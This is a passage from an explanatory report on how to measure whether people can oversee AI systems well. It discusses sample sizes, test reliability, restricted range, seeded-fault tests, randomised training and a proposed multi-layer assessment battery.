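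A study of 36 people has 80% power to detect a correlation only if it is about 0.45 or larger. With two faults per person and the reliabilities in this example, even a perfect true correlation would be observed as only 0.43 on average. A true correlation of 0.40 would produce a significant result about 17% of the time. That Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and resolving faults is therefore very weak evidence that no link exists.

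Small studies can also produce inflated correlations. With 36 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant. If the expected correlation is 0.17, any significant positive result will be nearly double that or more. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) warns that published correlations are too high on average when significant results are more likely to be published. The correlation of 0.34 between Python skill and resolving faults is just above the threshold for significance, so it may be an overestimate.

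Hedge and colleagues found that an experiment can produce dependable average results and still rank individuals badly. They had groups of students repeat well-known laboratory tasks after three weeks. One was the Stroop task, in which nearly everyone takes longer to name a word's colour when the word spells a different colour. The reliability of their measures averaged about 0.45, partly because people differed so little. Similarly, an experiment might show beyond doubt that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, yet be a poor way to find out which radiologists are hardest to mislead.

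When noise in individual trials weakens a correlation, recruiting more people makes the correlation easier to detect but does not restore its true size. Yang and Rouder (2026), in *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology*, simulated 200 people whose true abilities on two tasks came from a population with a correlation of 0.7. Their average scores correlated at only 0.41. If researchers average each person's results, they can reduce this distortion only by running more trials per person. They can instead use a hierarchical model, which estimates trial noise separately from the differences between people. In the simulation, such a model recovered a correlation close to 0.7.

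Twenty faults may be too few for d′, which also depends on false alarms. Hedge and colleagues explain that the difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score when the two are positively correlated. Hit rates and false-alarm rates rise and fall together whenever some people are more suspicious than others, so the study also needs plenty of sound outputs. Participants in the Python experiment spent an average of nearly eight minutes on each silent-fault task, so 20 faulty and 20 sound tasks would take each person more than five hours at that speed. If only 10% of the outputs were faulty, 20 faults would require 200 tasks and about 26 hours of work per person, which the researchers would have to spread over several weeks.

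### What each measure adds

Once the researchers have all the scores, they can test what each measure adds to the others, such as whether AI literacy still predicts d′ among programmers with equal task expertise. The usual method is a regression that adjusts for task expertise, but if the measure of task expertise is noisy, AI literacy can appear to predict d′ even when it adds nothing. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give the example of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. In simulations of 120 days each, they adjusted for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of the simulations.

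The same could happen with AI literacy. Suppose it does nothing for oversight but correlates at 0.5 with task expertise, which correlates at 0.5 with d′. AI literacy and d′ will then correlate at 0.25. Adjusting for a perfect measure of task expertise would reduce this to zero. Adjusting for a rough self-rating with a reliability of 0.4 would reduce it only to about 0.17, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that AI literacy predicts d′ beyond what task expertise predicts.

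A larger sample makes this mistake more likely, because researchers will detect the false link more often. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 3,000 people and a reliability of 0.4, the false-positive rate is 48% instead of the intended 5%. Noise can also hide a real effect. If the literacy test is less reliable than the programming test, the analysis will tend to attribute effects of AI literacy to task expertise.

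Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate a skill from several imperfect measures of it. The study would therefore need two or three measures of each kind of knowledge and many more than 87 people.

### Restricted range in groups of experts

Another problem with choosing only experts is that their AI literacy may vary too little to explain much of the difference in their oversight. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* (McManus, Dewberry and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with medical students. If every student admitted had three A grades at school, grades could not predict who did well at medical school, but it would not follow that applicants with three E grades would have done just as well.

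*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) reports a simulation in which an entrance test correlated at 0.57 with later success among all applicants, but at only 0.37 among the 20% admitted. McManus and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between selection measures and later results in six British studies. This rose to 0.45 after they corrected for restricted range, unreliable measures and the ceiling on school grades.

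It would be safer to recruit programmers with widely different levels of AI literacy than to recruit only AI specialists. In the worked example, suppose the researchers recruit only specialists, whose literacy scores are half as spread out as everyone else's. With 20 faults per person, the expected correlation falls from 0.30 to about 0.15, and the number of people needed rises from 87 to about 330. The researchers could correct for this if they knew how scores vary in the wider population, but the standard correction assumes the relationship is the same straight line at every level of literacy, and Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment suggests it may not be.

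However, the uncorrected figure is sometimes the useful one. A hospital choosing which of its radiologists should oversee its software needs to know how well a test distinguishes between those radiologists, not between them and the general public.

### A randomised training arm

Even if the correlation were large, the company would not know whether to buy an AI literacy course. After taking the first set of measurements, the researchers could randomly assign half of the programmers to a course on how coding agents fail and have the other half spend the same time on something unrelated. Without the untrained group, they could not separate the effect of the course from the effects of practice or of a better agent released in the meantime.

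Everyone would then take a second literacy test and review a new batch of code, some straight away and others several months later. If the course raised literacy scores but not d′, the kind of AI literacy it taught would not make people better overseers. If it raised neither, the course would have failed and the question would remain open. To have 80% power to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation in true skill, the study would need about 80 people in each group if the code each person reviewed contained 20 faults, or about 240 if it contained two.

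### Testing oversight directly

An employer who only wants to know who catches errors might not need a literacy test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes regularly measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch, to check that they are still competent and alert.

In the worked example, the correlation with true skill at catching faults would be 0.34 (0.40 × √0.71) for the literacy score and 0.39 (√0.15) for the result on a single seeded fault. Under these assumptions, an employer would learn slightly more about this skill from seeing how someone handles one fault than from a 12-question test of AI literacy. One fault is still far too few for a decision about someone's job. Hedge and colleagues cite a standard for cognitive tests in treatment research that sets 0.7 as the minimum reliability and 0.9 as the ideal. It would take 14 faults to reach the minimum and 51 to reach the ideal.

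Other professions already test detection directly. Many countries require airports to insert stored images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, partly to identify screeners who miss too many (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the exercise less effective. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, 124 professional screeners examined 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. None of the items came from the screeners' training system, so the screeners could not have memorised them.

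*Look how far we have come* explains that mammography programmes use test sets because cancer is so rare that judging a reader's performance from ordinary work can take several years. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared annual test results with the real screening records of 447 readers in England's National Health Service. Readers who were good at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women scored higher on the test than those who were poor at both. This is encouraging for direct tests, but reading a mammogram differs from deciding when to overrule software.

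Regulators have not settled how much testing to expect. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) anticipates methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist costs less, but an employer could complete one without learning whether its overseers catch the AI's errors.

### Tests that resemble the job

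A test can also ask people to make decisions like those in their work. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart and colleagues describe such a test for a US Navy robotics course. One question concerned an AI model that predicts failures in aircraft landing gear. The model's predictions were checked against engineers' reports, which often gave only vague descriptions such as "mechanical issue". Test-takers had to recognise that inconsistent labels would make it harder for the model to learn.

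The researchers compared this scenario test with a revised version of AILIT, a general AI literacy test. The table shows how strongly each test correlated with performance on three practical tasks among the ten people who completed everything.

| Practical task | General literacy test | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Collecting and organising photographs | 0.51 | 0.39 |
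| Training an image-recognition model | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The scenario test did better on two tasks and worse on the third. With ten people, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and only one of the six correlations does. None of the tasks measured how many wrong AI outputs people caught, so the results provide little evidence about oversight.

The course also improved trainees' scores on its own quizzes, but not clearly on the general test. The general test may have missed what they learned, but each group had only 13 trainees, and there was no randomly assigned comparison group. The trainees took the scenario test only after the course, so nobody knows whether it would have measured their progress any better.

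Cost is another problem. Bogart and colleagues plan to offer their training in fields such as public health and disaster response, and don't yet know whether each field needs its own test. The scenarios may have worked because they were set in the navy, or because they asked people to analyse a problem instead of recalling a fact. If they worked because of the setting, every occupation will need new questions.

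### A battery with minimum standards

Verí proposes combining several kinds of test in four layers:

- an objective test of basic knowledge, such as AICOS-S or GLAT
- a measure of how people check AI's claims, with a short verification task where actual performance matters
- a questionnaire about how they relied on AI, completed after a realistic problem
- a practical challenge designed for the job, such as supervising a coding agent that has made a faulty assumption

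A high score on one layer would not make up for a low score on another, because a single weakness in the person supervising a system can let it do serious harm. For example, even a perfect score on the knowledge test would not make up for giving an agent permission to change files when it only needed to read them.

But minimum standards also reject some capable people. If a competent overseer has an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four layers, only 66% of competent overseers will pass them all. A minimum score for AI literacy is especially hard to justify before a study has shown that AI literacy predicts error discrimination. Verí accepts that someone might manage an agent safely without being able to explain how the underlying model works.

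Nobody has tested the battery or established what its pass marks should be. Verí suggests recording what candidates do with an agent in a closed test environment, then examining samples of their work 30 and 60 days later for unsupported claims, unauthorised actions and work that others had to redo. This would be stronger evidence than a correlation between two tests taken on the same afternoon. However, employers would have to pay experts to write the challenges, mark the answers and examine the later work.

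They would also have to keep replacing the questions, because some would go out of date as AI products changed and candidates would learn the answers to others. Verí warns that people can easily prepare for vocabulary questions, but seeded faults have the same weakness. Once programmers know that the billing task ignores refunds, they can catch that fault without becoming any better at finding others. An employer that wants to keep measuring error discrimination needs a steady supply of new faults, and has to test each one on other people first to learn how difficult it is.
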